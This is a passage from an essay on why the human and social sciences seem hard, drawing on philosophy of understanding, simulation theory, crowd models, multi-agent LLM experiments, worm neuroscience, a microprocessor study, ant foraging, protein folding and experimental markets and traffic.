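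The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. Heninger and Johnson mostly discuss chaotic systems, where no amount of thought can replace missing data, while Sotala mostly discusses questions where forecasters could make better use of the data they have. Sotala adds that an agent can do well without predicting everything in advance, as chess experts do when they respond to each move. Similarly, a ship's captain who gets a good five-day forecast every morning can avoid most storms on a month-long voyage, even though nobody could have planned the route on the day the ship sailed.

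## The view that human scientists are well placed to study human systems

Many philosophers and social scientists have thought that students of human affairs have an advantage that physicists lack. They think the parity claim is backwards, because people are easier to understand if you are like them. A ship's captain has to rely on instruments and equations to know where a storm is heading, but to know where another captain will shelter from it, she can ask herself where she would go. Other writers doubt that the investigator's mind matters much either way. They attribute the slow progress of the human sciences to the data researchers can get and the questions they have to answer.

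### Understanding from within

The boldest argument for the advantage comes from Giambattista Vico, who taught rhetoric in Naples in the early eighteenth century. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Giambattista Vico* (2003) explains his principle that the true and the made are convertible, meaning that to know something fully is to know how it came to be. In Vico's view, only God can fully know nature, because God made it. But "the world of civil society has certainly been made by men" (quoted by EBSCO), so people can find its principles in their own minds. Vico had argued earlier that the mind doesn't know how it comes about, because it does not make itself. If both claims are right, people should understand their parliaments better than their own brains, which would cast doubt on premise 1, that understanding a system requires a model of its components.

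Vico's principle that people can understand what they have made depends on what counts as making. A committee makes a constitution much as a carpenter makes a table, but nobody makes a bank run or the price of bread that way. In 1767 the philosopher Adam Ferguson wrote that nations stumble upon institutions that result from human action but not from human design, a remark Hayek often quoted. Vico himself held that people often bring about things they never intended, and he attributed the results to providence. His principle therefore gives little help with the systems that economists find hardest.

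In the late nineteenth century, the philosopher Wilhelm Dilthey held that we explain nature but understand mental life. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empathy* (2008), philosophers around 1900 hailed empathy as the method uniquely suited to the human sciences, then almost entirely neglected it for the rest of the century. Dilthey probably meant more than empathy when he wrote of understanding. *How is empathy related to understanding?* points out that he seldom used the German word for empathy. He thought scholars understand people largely by interpreting what they leave behind, such as letters, laws and buildings.

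In *Economy and Society* (1922), the sociologist Max Weber described this advantage in terms close to the parity claim. He wrote that sociologists can understand why the individuals in a society act as they do, whereas biologists cannot understand cells in this sense. He added that this kind of understanding comes with more hypothetical and fragmentary results. An interpretation can make perfect sense and still be false, so Weber wanted sociologists to check it against what people usually do. He also repeated a saying that one need not have been Caesar to understand Caesar, which suggests that an investigator need not match the abilities of the person she studies.

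R. G. Collingwood took history as his model in *The Idea of History* (1946). A historian who asks why Brutus stabbed Caesar wants to know what Brutus was thinking, and she finds out by working through his reasons herself. This method can be used on people who died two thousand years ago, but not on natural objects such as comets. Collingwood limited it to thought because he did not believe anyone could relive another person's sensations or feelings.

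### Running one's own mind on another person's problem

In 1986 the philosophers Robert Gordon and Jane Heal turned this idea into a theory of how people predict each other in daily life, and Alvin Goldman soon joined them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as Mental Simulation* (1997) illustrates their simulation theory with a game of chess. To guess her opponent's next move, a player imagines having the opponent's goals and beliefs, works out what she would do, and predicts that the opponent will do the same. She needs no general knowledge of how minds work. The rival view is that people predict each other using an unspoken theory of psychology, much as an engineer uses a theory of materials to predict how a bridge will behave.

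If simulation theory is right, it weakens the argument from counting states, which holds that a model of a ten-bit person would fill the entire capacity of a ten-bit investigator. The chess player uses her own mind to model her opponent instead of building a second one alongside it. The main limitation is that she can't plan her own move while she is working out her opponent's.

Daniel Dennett objected in 1987 that simulation is a theory in disguise. If he imagines being a suspension bridge in a high wind, what he imagines depends on what he knows about physics, and he saw no reason why imagining being another person should be different. Heal and Goldman replied that other people, unlike bridges, are a good deal like the person imagining them, so someone can find out what a similar system will do by running the same process in herself. Frank Jackson answered in 1999 that she must then assume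 that other people are like her, which is already a piece of theory. But simulation may work because people are alike, whether or not they have any beliefs about the matter, just as salt dissolves in water because of its molecular structure, whether or not anyone knows any chemistry.

If that reply succeeds, premise 2 is wrong about one important kind of equal, those whose minds are like the investigator's. She can model a mind like her own with less effort than an unfamiliar kind of mind, because only the unfamiliar kind requires a theory. This advantage depends on likeness rather than equal ability. A mother, for example, can often guess what her three-year-old will do next, even though she is far more capable than the child.

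Heal restricted the method to cases where one thought gives a reason for another. Someone who wants sushi, and believes she can get it by calling a certain restaurant, will probably call, and anyone can predict this by imagining having the same desire and belief. If she has just taken an unfamiliar drug, imagining her situation won't show how she will behave, and a friend would need to know what the drug does. Under this restriction, an economist can use the method to work out why a shopkeeper cuts her prices when a rival opens next door, but not how many more mistakes a trader makes after a night without sleep.

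### How well people read each other

The psychologist William Ickes and his colleagues measured how accurately people can tell what others are thinking. They filmed pairs of people talking in a waiting room. Each person then watched the film, stopped it wherever she remembered having a particular thought or feeling, and wrote it down. Next she watched the film again, with pauses where the other person had stopped it, and guessed what that person had written. Judges compared the guesses with the originals. On a scale from 0 to 100 per cent, strangers averaged about 20, close friends and married couples reached about 35 at most, and hardly anyone scored above 60. Being alike seems to give people some insight into each other, but an investigator who is wrong about most of her subjects' thoughts is poorly equipped to make detailed predictions.

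If people predict others by using their own minds, as simulation theory claims, they should often forget to set aside their own knowledge and tastes. In 1990 Elizabeth Newton, a doctoral student at Stanford, asked people to tap the rhythms of well-known songs on a table. The tappers, who could hear the tunes in their heads, expected listeners to recognise half of the songs. The listeners recognised 3 out of 120. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that such errors are common enough to count in favour of simulation theory. However, they don't show that people simulate each other well.

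The tappers' mistake also gives some reason to doubt step (5), that a more capable investigator would be better placed. The tappers failed because they knew more than the listeners. An investigator who knew and understood far more than ordinary people might be worse than we are at simulating them, and would then have to rely on a theory instead.

People also expect others to choose as they do. In 1977 Lee Ross and his colleagues asked students to walk round campus wearing a large advertising board. Those who agreed estimated that about 62 per cent of other students would agree, while those who refused estimated that about 67 per cent would refuse. The two groups could not both be right, but the psychologist Robyn Dawes later pointed out that both could have been reasonable. If a student knows only her own choice, and began by considering every possible percentage of students agreeing equally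 likely, Bayes' rule gives an estimate that two thirds of the others will choose as she did, which is close to what both groups said. So a person's own choice is evidence about other people, but only about as much as any other single person's choice would be.

Trying harder to see things from someone else's side does not seem to help people understand them. In 25 experiments that Tal Eyal, Mary Steffel and Nicholas Epley published in 2018, people who deliberately took another person's perspective were no more accurate about that person's feelings, preferences or opinions, though they became more accurate when they asked the person.

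### From one mind to a million

Even a researcher who could simulate any person perfectly would have trouble understanding a society. Suppose she needs one minute to put herself in someone's place and reach that person's decision. She could simulate a jury in 12 minutes, but a town of 10,000 would take her almost a week without sleep, and a city of a million would take nearly two years. By then everyone would have reacted to one another's decisions, and she would have to start again.

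A scientist studying a society could save time by simulating one typical citizen, but this works only if the differences between citizens cancel out. In 1978 the sociologist Mark Granovetter described a crowd in which they don't. Each of 100 people will join a riot once a certain number of others have joined. One person needs no others, another needs one, another needs two, and so on up to 99. The first person breaks a window, which brings in the second, and eventually all 100 are rioting. If the person who needed one other rioter needs two instead, the first person still breaks a window but nobody follows.

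The average number of rioters that people need to see before joining in has risen only from 49.5 to 49.51. A researcher who interviewed everyone in the crowd and made a single small mistake could predict a riot of 100 people when there will be one vandal. Anyone can imagine wanting company before throwing a stone. This understanding from within explains each person's decision but not the size of the riot, which depends on how the decisions combine. A child who knew all 100 numbers could do the arithmetic, so in this case the researcher's main problem is getting the data.

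### What researchers are allowed to see

Ozzie Gooen thinks that limited access to data is a large part of the problem in real societies too. In *Are the social sciences challenging because of fundamental difficulties*, he compares human groups with web services, which can consist of many programs running on many machines. Engineers can manage these services because they can read organised records of everything that goes in and out, log in to a faulty machine, and experiment on a separate copy. Psychologists usually have only a brief snapshot of a group such as college students. They can seldom collect much more data about one puzzling participant, mostly because this would invade her privacy.

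Gooen also blames politics, which encourages researchers to collect evidence for what they already believe, and fear of what a powerful social science could do. Advertisers and propagandists would be among the first to take an interest if psychologists became much better at predicting people. He guessed, with 90 per cent confidence, that removing political incentives would increase the number of fundamental innovations in the social sciences by 5 to 40 per cent. He put the increase from removing privacy concerns at 20 to 1,000 per cent, and from removing fears about power at 5 to 10,000 per cent. The last range runs from almost no change to about a hundred times as many innovations. Gooen described the essay as speculation, and his ranges are too wide to show whether access matters more than the subject does.

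How much limited access holds back an investigator depends partly on the investigator's ability. Gooen notes that software can infer much of a person's personality from a Facebook profile. A more capable investigator might therefore learn from a little public information what an ordinary one could learn only from private records. But greater ability cannot replace records that nobody made.

### Choosing the questions

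Part of the gap between the sciences may come from how people judge them. Herrmann, Mohseni and Avakian, in *Why Are The Human Sciences Hard?*, assume that a field's reputation depends on its best predictions rather than its average ones. Physicists are famous for predicting eclipses, and few people fault them for being unable to predict where a particular atom will be in a moment.

Their model treats a field as a set of prediction tasks, each with a hardness, and measures the field by its easiest task. Suppose that hardness is spread evenly from 0 to 1 and that the tasks are independent. The chance that one task is harder than x is 1 − x, so the chance that all n tasks are harder than x is (1 − x)ⁿ. Adding this up over every x from 0 to 1 gives the average hardness of the easiest task:

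1/(n + 1).

The easiest of 10 tasks has an average difficulty of 0.09, and the easiest of 1,000 has an average difficulty of 0.001. A field that can try 1,000 questions will therefore seem far more successful than one limited to 10, even if its questions are no easier on average.

Herrmann and colleagues think that natural scientists usually have more freedom than social scientists to choose what they study. A physicist who cannot predict single gas particles can study temperature, pressure and volume instead, which follow simple laws. An education researcher whose government wants to know whether a programme will raise pupils' earnings has to work on that question, even if it is intractable. Similarly, economists can't stop studying inflation and recessions just because something else would be easier to predict.

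Their other hypothesis, "Fruit in the Hand", is that evolution and upbringing have already solved the easiest problems about people. For example, everyone knows that if someone in a room of quietly working philosophers screams and smashes a glass, the others will stop and look up, so no psychologist gets credit for predicting it. In the model, removing the easiest of ten tasks raises the average hardness of the easiest one left from 0.09 to 0.18, whereas removing one at random raises it only to 0.10. The average is also 0.10 in a field of 1,000 tasks that has lost its easiest 100, so the easiest task left there is slightly harder than in a field that started with ten and lost none.

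People's everyday abilities can also be harder to reproduce than famous results in physics. An astronomer can predict the orbits of the Sun and eight planets from 63 numbers, which give the mass, position and velocity of each. Most people recognise faces without effort, but some of the first neural networks to become known for doing so had more than 100 million adjustable numbers. On this view, the advantage that Vico and Weber described is real, but people take it for granted and ask social scientists only the questions it doesn't answer.

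Herrmann and colleagues put the chance that their hypotheses explain more than 1 per cent of the variation between fields at about 50 per cent, and the chance that they explain more than half at well under 1 per cent. They accept that questions about people may also be harder in themselves. A reader of their post objected that physicists answered their original questions rather than swapping them for easier ones. In the reader's account, physicists found out how the heavens move, then what heat and electricity are, then what is inside the atom. Herrmann and colleagues replied that physicists dropped a huge number of other questions, which are now forgotten because nobody was committed to answering them.

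Other readers attributed the difference in progress to the researchers. One thought that social scientists, apart from economists, are less able on average than physical scientists. This resembles step (5), since abler investigators would do better, but it compares social scientists with physicists and not with the people they study. Abler people may also have gone into physics because it already had impressive mathematics, in which case the difference in ability is partly a result of the difference in progress.

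Another reader blamed public demand. People badly want to know what to eat and how to raise children, so a researcher can become rich and famous by claiming to know, even when no available method could provide the answer. Few people care what lies beneath the ice of a distant moon, so planetary scientists with little evidence lose little by admitting ignorance. If this is the cause, replacing every psychologist with a physicist would help only briefly, because the physicists would soon face the same temptations.

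The researcher Katja Grace asked why people regard the study of human beings as easy and the study of rocks and numbers as hard, when human beings are so much more complicated. One answer she considered is that the study of people is too hard for anyone to get far. It therefore accumulates few difficult theories for students to master, and success in it does little to show that someone is clever, so clever people go elsewhere. She doubted this explanation because social scientists do make progress, and those who make it are presumably abler than most. She suggested instead that everyone has intuitions about people, which make the subject feel understandable whether or not the intuitions are any good.

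### Societies that researchers can rerun

Researchers can't lift Gooen's restrictions for a human town, but they can come close to lifting them for populations of language models, the programs behind chatbots. Each agent is a copy of a model with its own instructions and sometimes its own memory. Researchers can keep every message, rerun the same population, and ask one agent the same question thousands of times. If lack of access is what limits social scientists, these populations should be much easier to explain than human towns.

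In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) had 24 LLM agents play a naming game. In each interaction, two agents chosen at random each picked one of ten letters, and they scored points if the letters matched. Each agent remembered its last five interactions and was not told that it belonged to a group. With all four models tested, the population settled on a single letter, usually within 15 rounds. Populations settled on some letters more often than others, even with two models whose agents showed no significant preference on their first move.

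To find out why, the researchers reduced the choice to two letters, M and Q. An agent that matched its partner the first time almost always repeated its letter, and one that failed almost always switched. The preference for M appeared in the third interaction. After two failures in a particular order, agents chose M 85 per cent of the time, but after the same history with the letters exchanged, they chose Q only 45 per cent of the time. M then appeared in more successful matches, which made agents still more likely to choose it. This explains how unbiased agents produce a biased group, but not why the model treats the two histories differently.

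The switch to two letters was necessary because the number of possible histories grows quickly with the number of letters. With two letters, an interaction can go four ways, so a full memory of five interactions can hold any of 1,024 histories. With ten letters, it can hold any of ten billion. No researcher can test an agent on all of these, even with complete access.

In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) recorded how likely a model was to choose each of two words after every possible history of the game. They then used this table in place of the model, which let them simulate far larger populations. The group's preference could strengthen the agents' initial preference, reverse it, or appear where there was none. Agents from four models had almost the same initial leaning between "her" and "his", yet populations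 of agents from two of the models settled on "her" and populations from the other two settled on "his". A researcher who studied only single agents at the start of the game would have missed this difference.

But larger populations were easier to predict. In one case, the share of runs that ended with the more successful word rose from 63 per cent in a small population to 72, 98 and then 100 per cent as the population grew. This is because early luck, which decides the outcome in a small group, averages out in a large one. The size at which the result became certain ranged from 2 agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words. Above that size, equations for the average agent were enough to predict which word would win. In a few cases, large populations never settled on a word.

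One objection to such experiments is that the models may only be repeating what they have read about naming games. *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) answers that some preferences appear only in groups and that small committed minorities can overturn a convention. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) traces one such change through the record of who spoke to whom. Six agents that never switched from their own word took 162 interactions to completely replace a convention that all 24 agents had held. Every failed match with one of the six gave another agent a reason to change. This was a single run, selected because it converged, but historians seldom have such a complete record of how a custom died out.

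### Measuring the components in context

Granovetter had to invent the numbers for his crowd, but Baumann and Starnini (2026), in *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, could measure theirs. Each of 1,000 agents saw how many of the accounts it followed had shared a political post, and decided whether to share it too. For each post, the researchers asked the model about each combination of followed accounts and sharers 200 times, which took about two million questions per post. An agent decides again whenever another of its contacts shares, so if f₁, f₂ and so on are its chances of sharing at each step, the chance that it has shared by the time m contacts have done so is

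1 − (1 − f₁)(1 − f₂)…(1 − fₘ).

For example, if its chances of sharing at three successive steps are 10, 20 and 30 per cent, it has about a 50 per cent chance of sharing by the third.

From these measurements, Baumann and Starnini predicted how far each post would spread and how many initial sharers it needed to spread widely, and full simulations with the language model mostly agreed. The predictions failed when they ignored how many accounts an agent followed. An agent almost never shared a post when 2 of its 10 contacts had shared it, but when 20 of 100 had, it shared the post between 20 and 94 per cent of the time, depending on the post. On one sparse network, a post about gun rights could start with under 2 per cent of the agents and reach 73 per cent, but a calculation from the average response failed to predict this.

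Baumann and Starnini say that the agreement is to be expected, because their agents had no memory and responded only to what was in the question. Their study used one small model, one wording and four posts. Researchers can rarely measure a person's responses like this, and people may behave differently in a laboratory than elsewhere. Still, the method doesn't rely on the researcher's likeness to the agent or require a theory of what happens inside it.

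Agents that argue with one another are harder to predict. El, Paeng and colleagues (2026), in *Physics of Agents*, studied about 10,000 communities, most of them with 32 agents, that discussed mathematics problems or political statements for eight rounds. They adapted a model that physicists use for magnets, in which each atom tends to line up with its neighbours. The probability that an agent will agree with a statement in the next round is

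1/(1 + e⁻ʰ),

where h adds up the pull of the agent's contacts and its own leaning. Suppose that three contacts agree and one disagrees, each has a pull of 0.5, and the agent has no leaning of its own. Then h is 1 and the probability is 73 per cent.

El and colleagues scored predictions on a scale where always expecting agents to keep their present opinion earned 50 out of 100. Their model scored 75 to 86 when predicting one round ahead. When given only the initial opinions, it scored 61 to 77 over the whole discussion, compared with 53 to 65 for assuming that no agent ever changed sides. It also reproduced how often communities reached agreement, stayed split or changed sides, with an average error of 3 to 5 percentage points. But when the researchers reran a community with the same agents, network and question, it often ended differently. El and colleagues could explain the principle and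 predict the pattern but not the particular case, much as Hayek expected of societies. The missing detail was partly chance in how the models generate text, which no record of the earlier runs could have supplied.

Simple descriptions can hold across a range of group sizes. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) uses two numbers, the pull of the majority and a built-in preference, to describe how agents respond to a group's opinion, and the same formula fitted groups of 20 to 500. Larger changes of scale need more care. According to *Predicting the scale limits of social mechanisms in agent societies* (2026), a large simulation may behave differently from a small one because a social mechanism no longer reaches everyone, because the agents ignore information they have, or because of how the researchers observe them.

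### A full record without experiments

Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents that opened in January 2026, gives researchers a record on the scale of a real society, but without the control they would have in a laboratory. De Marzo, Marin and Garcia (2026), in *Collective Behavior of AI Agents*, collected over 4 million posts and 19 million comments from about 185,000 agents. They found many of the patterns seen on human sites. For example, a few posts got most of the attention, and new comments arrived about a tenth as fast after ten hours as after one.

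One pattern differed from Reddit, a similar site for people. On Reddit, posts with ten times as many comments get about ten times as many upvotes, but on Moltbook they got only about six times as many. De Marzo and colleagues ruled out four explanations, including downvotes and the standing of the author, and the cause is still unknown. They had nearly everything the agents wrote, but they could not rerun the site with one thing changed.

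Researchers could not even tell from the record who was acting, because human owners could prompt their agents to post, or post in their names. Agents left to themselves wake up on a regular schedule, so Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, used the timing of posts to judge which agents were autonomous. Among those with enough posts to judge, only 15 per cent posted regularly enough to seem autonomous, while 55 per cent posted irregularly, which suggested human involvement. Li also traced six phenomena that had made the site famous, such as agents founding a religion, and none clearly began with an autonomous agent. Researchers could not rely on how the agents described themselves either. *MoltNet* (2026), a study of 148,000 agents, reports that they responded strongly to rewards and local norms but matched their declared personas only weakly.

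Gooen's comparison with software needs a qualification, because engineers can test a copy of a system as well as read its records. The best explanations of agent populations came from researchers who could do both. Social scientists who obtained every private message in a city would, like De Marzo, have only records, and would still need experiments to find out why people behaved as they did.

Most of the agents in these experiments were small or older models, so their simplicity may have helped as much as the researchers' access did. El and colleagues also tested a group of 64 agents, half of them running GPT-5.6-sol, a far more capable model than those in their main experiments. Their method's predictions one round ahead scored 82 on political statements and 80 on mathematics, about the same as with the weaker models. But these agents could only take one of two sides and send short messages,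 and they had no reason to make themselves hard to predict, so a more capable agent had little opportunity to act differently from a simpler one.

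## Whether intelligent components make a system harder to understand

If the parity claim is right, investigators should find systems of simple parts easier to understand than systems of people, so El and colleagues' success with more capable agents should be unusual. The table sorts some systems by how intelligent their components are and how well scientists understand them.

| | Better understood | Poorly understood |
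|---|---|---|
| **Simple components** | How ant colonies adjust their foraging; the shapes of proteins, since about 2020 | The nervous system of a small worm; the weather a month ahead; Rule 30 |
| **Intelligent components** | Simple auctions; the flow of traffic along a road | Stock market bubbles; recessions; close elections |

The parity claim predicts the top left and bottom right cells. The other two are only weak evidence against it, since anyone who looks for exceptions to a tendency can usually find some. The table refutes only the claim that systems with more intelligent parts are always harder to understand. It is more informative to ask why each system is easy or hard.

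### A worm with 302 neurons

Scientists have mapped more individual nervous systems of *C. elegans*, a roundworm about a millimetre long, than of any other animal. Hermaphrodites have exactly 302 neurons and males roughly 387 (Northeastern Global News, *Researchers open up a can of worms to study how brains work*, 2026). Biologists published the first full wiring diagram in 1986, after 15 years of work (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, 2025). It shows about 5,000 chemical synapses, where one neuron releases a substance that acts on another, and 600 gap junctions, where electrical signals pass directly between neurons.

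Twenty-five years later, the researcher Dalrymple set out to simulate the worm and wrote that it would be extremely surprising if the problem were still open in 2020. Asterisk's *We can, must, and will simulate nematode brains* (2025) reports that Dalrymple gave up in 2012 and that the problem was still open in 2025. Many of the neurons still have no known function (Emmons, 2024, *Comprehensive analysis of the C. elegans connectome reveals novel circuits and functions*).

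One reason is that a wiring diagram leaves out much of how neurons affect each other. *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics* (Morrison and Young, 2025) points out that the diagram gives the number of synapses between two neurons but not whether they excite or inhibit, and many connections do some of each. Neurons also release substances that reach other neurons without passing through a synapse. Zanichelli and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers used light to activate neurons in the worm's head and recorded how others responded, covering 23,433 pairs. The signals often went where the diagram did not predict.

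The diagram may still be a better guide than this suggests. *Bridging the gap between the connectome and whole-brain activity in C. elegans* presents a model that allows connections only where the diagram shows them, with strengths fitted to recordings of the same kind. In worms whose recordings were not used for fitting, the model matched the neurons' responses 92 per cent as well as repeated measurements matched one another. A model with a shuffled diagram did much worse, and adding connections that were not in the diagram didn't help. Many of the puzzling signals seem to have travelled through several neurons. But the model required recordings as well as the diagram, and it predicted the activity of neurons rather than the worm's behaviour.

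Models of the worm's behaviour cover only parts of it. BAAIWorm, a 2024 simulation with 136 neurons and a body, moves in a realistic zigzag towards an attractive chemical but does little else. Morrison and Young modelled 15 neurons that control whether the worm crawls forwards or backwards. Their model switches direction much as real worms do, provided that it receives the recorded activity of 112 other neurons. *Predicting and controlling nonlinear neuro-mechanical locomotion dynamics* (2026) predicts a worm's movements from recordings of its neurons, though no experiment records all of them at once. None of these models derives the worm's full range of behaviour from its wiring.

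Even a simulation that moved exactly like a worm might not explain how a worm works. *The digital sphinx* (2026) connected a simulated worm nervous system to a simulated fly body and trained an artificial neural network to translate between them. The simulated fly walked very much like a real one, even though worms have no legs. The paper calls this result biologically meaningless, because the trained network could compensate for whatever was wrong with the rest of the simulation.

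The main obstacle seems to be a lack of data. The Transmitter's *Whole-brain, bottom-up neuroscience* explains that existing datasets are too small to model the whole worm, and that the data on wiring, molecules and activity come from different animals. Zanichelli and colleagues report that networks trained on recordings from 284 worms could predict neural activity about 20 steps of 0.7 seconds ahead. Each doubling of the data divided the error by about 1.57, so predicting 180 steps, or about two minutes, might take roughly five doublings, or recordings from some 8,400 worms. Few people are available to make these recordings, as Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on emulating the brain of any species.

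Neither a neuron nor the whole worm can plan or calculate nearly as well as a person, so the difficulty of understanding the worm can't come from an investigator facing an equal. A defender of the parity claim could reply that neurons are not simple, since the receiving side of a worm's synapse has about half as many proteins as a mammal's, but this complexity doesn't make a neuron as capable as a person.

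### A chip that engineers already understand

Better data might not be enough to understand a system. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied the methods of neuroscience to a processor they already understood, the 3,510-transistor chip from a 1970s Atari games console. They used a simulation that gave them the state of every transistor at every moment, and treated the games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall as three kinds of behaviour.

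An engineer would explain that the processor reads an instruction from memory, decodes it, carries it out on numbers held in small stores called registers, and then reads the next one. Jonas and Kording hoped their methods would lead towards this explanation.

They began by removing one transistor at a time, as neuroscientists study the effects of brain damage. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and removing any one of 1,560 others stopped all three games from starting. The other 385 were necessary for some games but not others. A transistor needed only for Donkey Kong may just help to add two numbers, which the other games did not need at that stage, but a researcher could mistakenly conclude that it is specialized for Donkey Kong.

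Other methods were misleading in similar ways. Some transistors switched on at rates that closely followed the brightness of the last dot on the screen, though they had no direct connection with it. Average activity in different areas of the chip had rhythms like those of a brain, but these were by-products. A statistical test for influence between areas found several real connections but missed others. When Jonas and Kording reduced the whole chip's activity to six signals, some of these corresponded to the chip's clock and to whether it was reading or writing. Both are real features of the chip, but knowing them does little to explain how it computes.

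Transistors have no intelligence and the data were complete, so neither intelligent components nor missing data can explain the failure. Jonas and Kording blamed the methods, which look for parts associated with a behaviour. The engineer's explanation instead describes how transistors form gates, gates form adders and adders form larger units. They also admitted that they had made the task harder than necessary by recording only the first moments of each game, and that they would have learned more from removing transistors if they had made the chip repeat a single calculation. Brains also differ from chips, so a method that fails on a chip might work better on a brain.

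The chip could go in either column of the table. A small team designed it, and many students learn how such chips work, yet two able scientists with perfect data could not recover the explanation by these methods. The components were the same in both cases and the investigators were presumably about equally intelligent, but the engineers had a better idea of what to look for. The comparison is limited, though, because engineers build chips in layers partly so that people can understand them. Nobody designed the worm or the economy that way, so they may have no equally neat explanation.

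### Ants and proteins

An ant has about 250,000 neurons, so each component of a colony is far more complicated than the worm's nervous system. Even so, biologists have a good explanation of how some colonies adjust their foraging to the food supply.

The biologist Deborah Gordon has spent decades studying harvester ants in the deserts of the American Southwest, where they collect scattered seeds. No ant directs the others. Foragers wait just inside the nest and are more likely to go out when they meet many ants returning with seeds. A forager usually keeps searching until it finds a seed, so when seeds are plentiful the ants return sooner, meetings become more frequent and more ants leave. When Gordon and her colleagues intercepted returning ants, fewer foragers went out. They also found that foragers respond to glass beads coated with the right mixture of chemicals from ants and seeds.

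In 2012 Gordon and two engineers, Balaji Prabhakar and Katherine Dektar, turned this into a model. The rate at which ants leave rises by a fixed amount whenever an ant returns with food, and falls with each departure and over time. The model's rate closely matches the actual rate from minute to minute. Gordon could leave out nearly all of an ant's 250,000 neurons because, in this case, the ant responds mainly to how often it meets successful foragers.

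This explanation accounts for the rate of foraging but does not predict which ant will leave next or where it will go, and much of what colonies do is still unexplained. Gordon could also compare hundreds of colonies and interfere with them freely. An economist studying why people go to work could not stop half of them on the way home. Even if she could, people would talk about it, and some would change their behaviour because they knew about the experiment rather than because fewer commuters had returned.

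Proteins used to be hard to predict from their components. A protein is a chain of amino acids, of which there are 20 common kinds, and it folds into a shape that largely determines what it does. By the early 1970s biochemists had good evidence that the order of the amino acids is often enough to fix the shape, but for decades they could not reliably predict the shape from the order. There seemed to be far too many possible shapes to search. If each link in a chain of 100 could take just three positions, the chain would have 3¹⁰⁰ possible shapes, or about 5 × 10⁴⁷. Cyrus Levinthal pointed out in 1969 that a protein could never try them all, yet many proteins fold in less than a second.

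In 2020, DeepMind's program AlphaFold 2 achieved a median score of about 92 out of 100 in a regular contest to predict protein shapes, close to the accuracy of laboratory measurements. It had learnt from about 170,000 shapes that scientists had measured. It also compared each protein with its relatives in other species. If two amino acids far apart on the chain tend to change together, they probably touch when the protein folds, and a few such clues rule out most possible shapes.

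A scientist judging by the record in 2015 would have called protein shapes intractable, yet AlphaFold 2 can now predict many of them. Decades of failure in economics are therefore weak evidence that economies will always be impossible to understand. But a given protein usually folds the same way every time, and 170,000 known structures were available to learn from, whereas there has been only one Great Depression. AlphaFold 2 also doesn't explain how the chain reaches its final shape, so scientists' ability to predict protein shapes improved much more than their ability to explain folding.

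### Markets whose traders do not think

A proper test of the parity claim would change only the intelligence of a system's components. The economists Dhananjay Gode and Shyam Sunder came close to this in 1993, when they compared markets of business students with markets of simple computer programs under the same rules. Each buyer had a value for the goods and each seller had a cost, and anyone could make or accept an offer at any time. Gode and Sunder measured efficiency, the traders' total gain as a share of the largest possible gain.

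The programs chose their prices at random. When they could trade at a loss, efficiency was often poor, and in one market it was about half the maximum. Gode and Sunder then added a budget rule that prevented buyers from bidding above their value and sellers from asking below their cost. The programs still chose prices at random within those limits, with no memory and no strategy for making a profit. Their average efficiency rose to about 99 per cent, roughly the same as the students'.

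A small example shows how the rule can make good trades likely without any thought from the traders. Suppose that two buyers value an item at 100 and 60, and that two sellers have costs of 40 and 80. Buyers bid at random between 0 and their values, and sellers ask at random between their costs and 100. The best trade is between the buyer at 100 and the seller at 40, which produces a gain of 60. Their bid and ask allow a trade 30 per cent of the time. The chance is 10 per cent for the buyer at 100 and the seller at 80, and under 6 per cent for the buyer at 60 and the seller at 40. The rule prevents the last pair from trading, which would lose 20. The best trade is therefore the most likely to happen first, even though no trader is looking for it.

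Gary Becker had made a similar point in 1962. If people with £10 each spend a random share of it on apples, they spend £5 on average. That buys five apples at £1 each but only two and a half at £2. Demand falls when the price rises, as in textbook economics, because people's budgets are limited rather than because they make good decisions.

These results count against premise 1, because they show that an economist can predict some features of a market without modelling anyone's mind. But traders' minds may still matter for other features. The students' prices settled from one trading period to the next, while the programs' prices repeated the same wide swings each time. In 1997 Dave Cliff and Janet Bruten showed that with some patterns of supply and demand, random traders' average price misses the textbook equilibrium. Gode and Sunder's traders also had fixed values and could not buy in order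 to resell, so they had no reason to consider what anyone else was thinking.

### How intelligence comes to matter again

In 1988 Vernon Smith, Gerry Suchanek and Arlington Williams published experiments in which traders could resell the shares they bought. Each share paid an average dividend of 24 cents in each of 15 rounds and was then worthless, so it was worth $3.60 at the start and 24 cents less after every round. The traders knew this, yet in many sessions the price rose far above a share's worth and then crashed. Paying $4 for a share worth $2 may be sensible for a trader who expects to sell it for $5. To predict the price, an investigator now has to know what traders expect of one another, as in Keynes's newspaper contest. The bubbles mostly disappeared once the same people had taken part a couple of times, so traders who are equals can learn what to expect.

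Traffic contains both kinds of situation. On a single road, a driver's intelligence hardly matters, because she can't drive through the car in front and needs time to react when it brakes. A philosopher stuck behind a lorry travels at the speed of the lorry. In the 1930s the engineer Bruce Greenshields proposed that average speed falls in a straight line as a road fills up. If cars travel at 80 kilometres an hour on an empty road and stand still when there are 120 of them per kilometre, then with k cars per kilometre the number passing each hour is

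80k(1 − k/120).

The flow is highest, at 2,400 cars an hour, when k is 60. It is 1,800 at both 30 and 90 cars per kilometre, so a road can carry the same number of cars an hour at a high or low speed. Real roads don't follow the straight line exactly, but beyond a certain density, adding cars still reduces the flow.

Dietrich Braess showed in 1968 that when drivers choose their own routes and have to allow for one another, a new road can make every journey longer. Suppose that 4,000 drivers can take either of two routes. Each route has a wide stretch, which always takes 45 minutes, and a narrow stretch, which takes one minute for every 100 cars on it. The drivers split evenly, so each journey takes 20 + 45 = 65 minutes. The city then builds a very fast link that lets drivers use both narrow stretches and avoid both wide ones. A narrow stretch never takes more than 40 minutes, even with all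 4,000 drivers on it, so everyone uses both and the journey takes 80 minutes. Nobody can save time by going back to a wide stretch, because their journey would then take 40 + 45 = 85 minutes.

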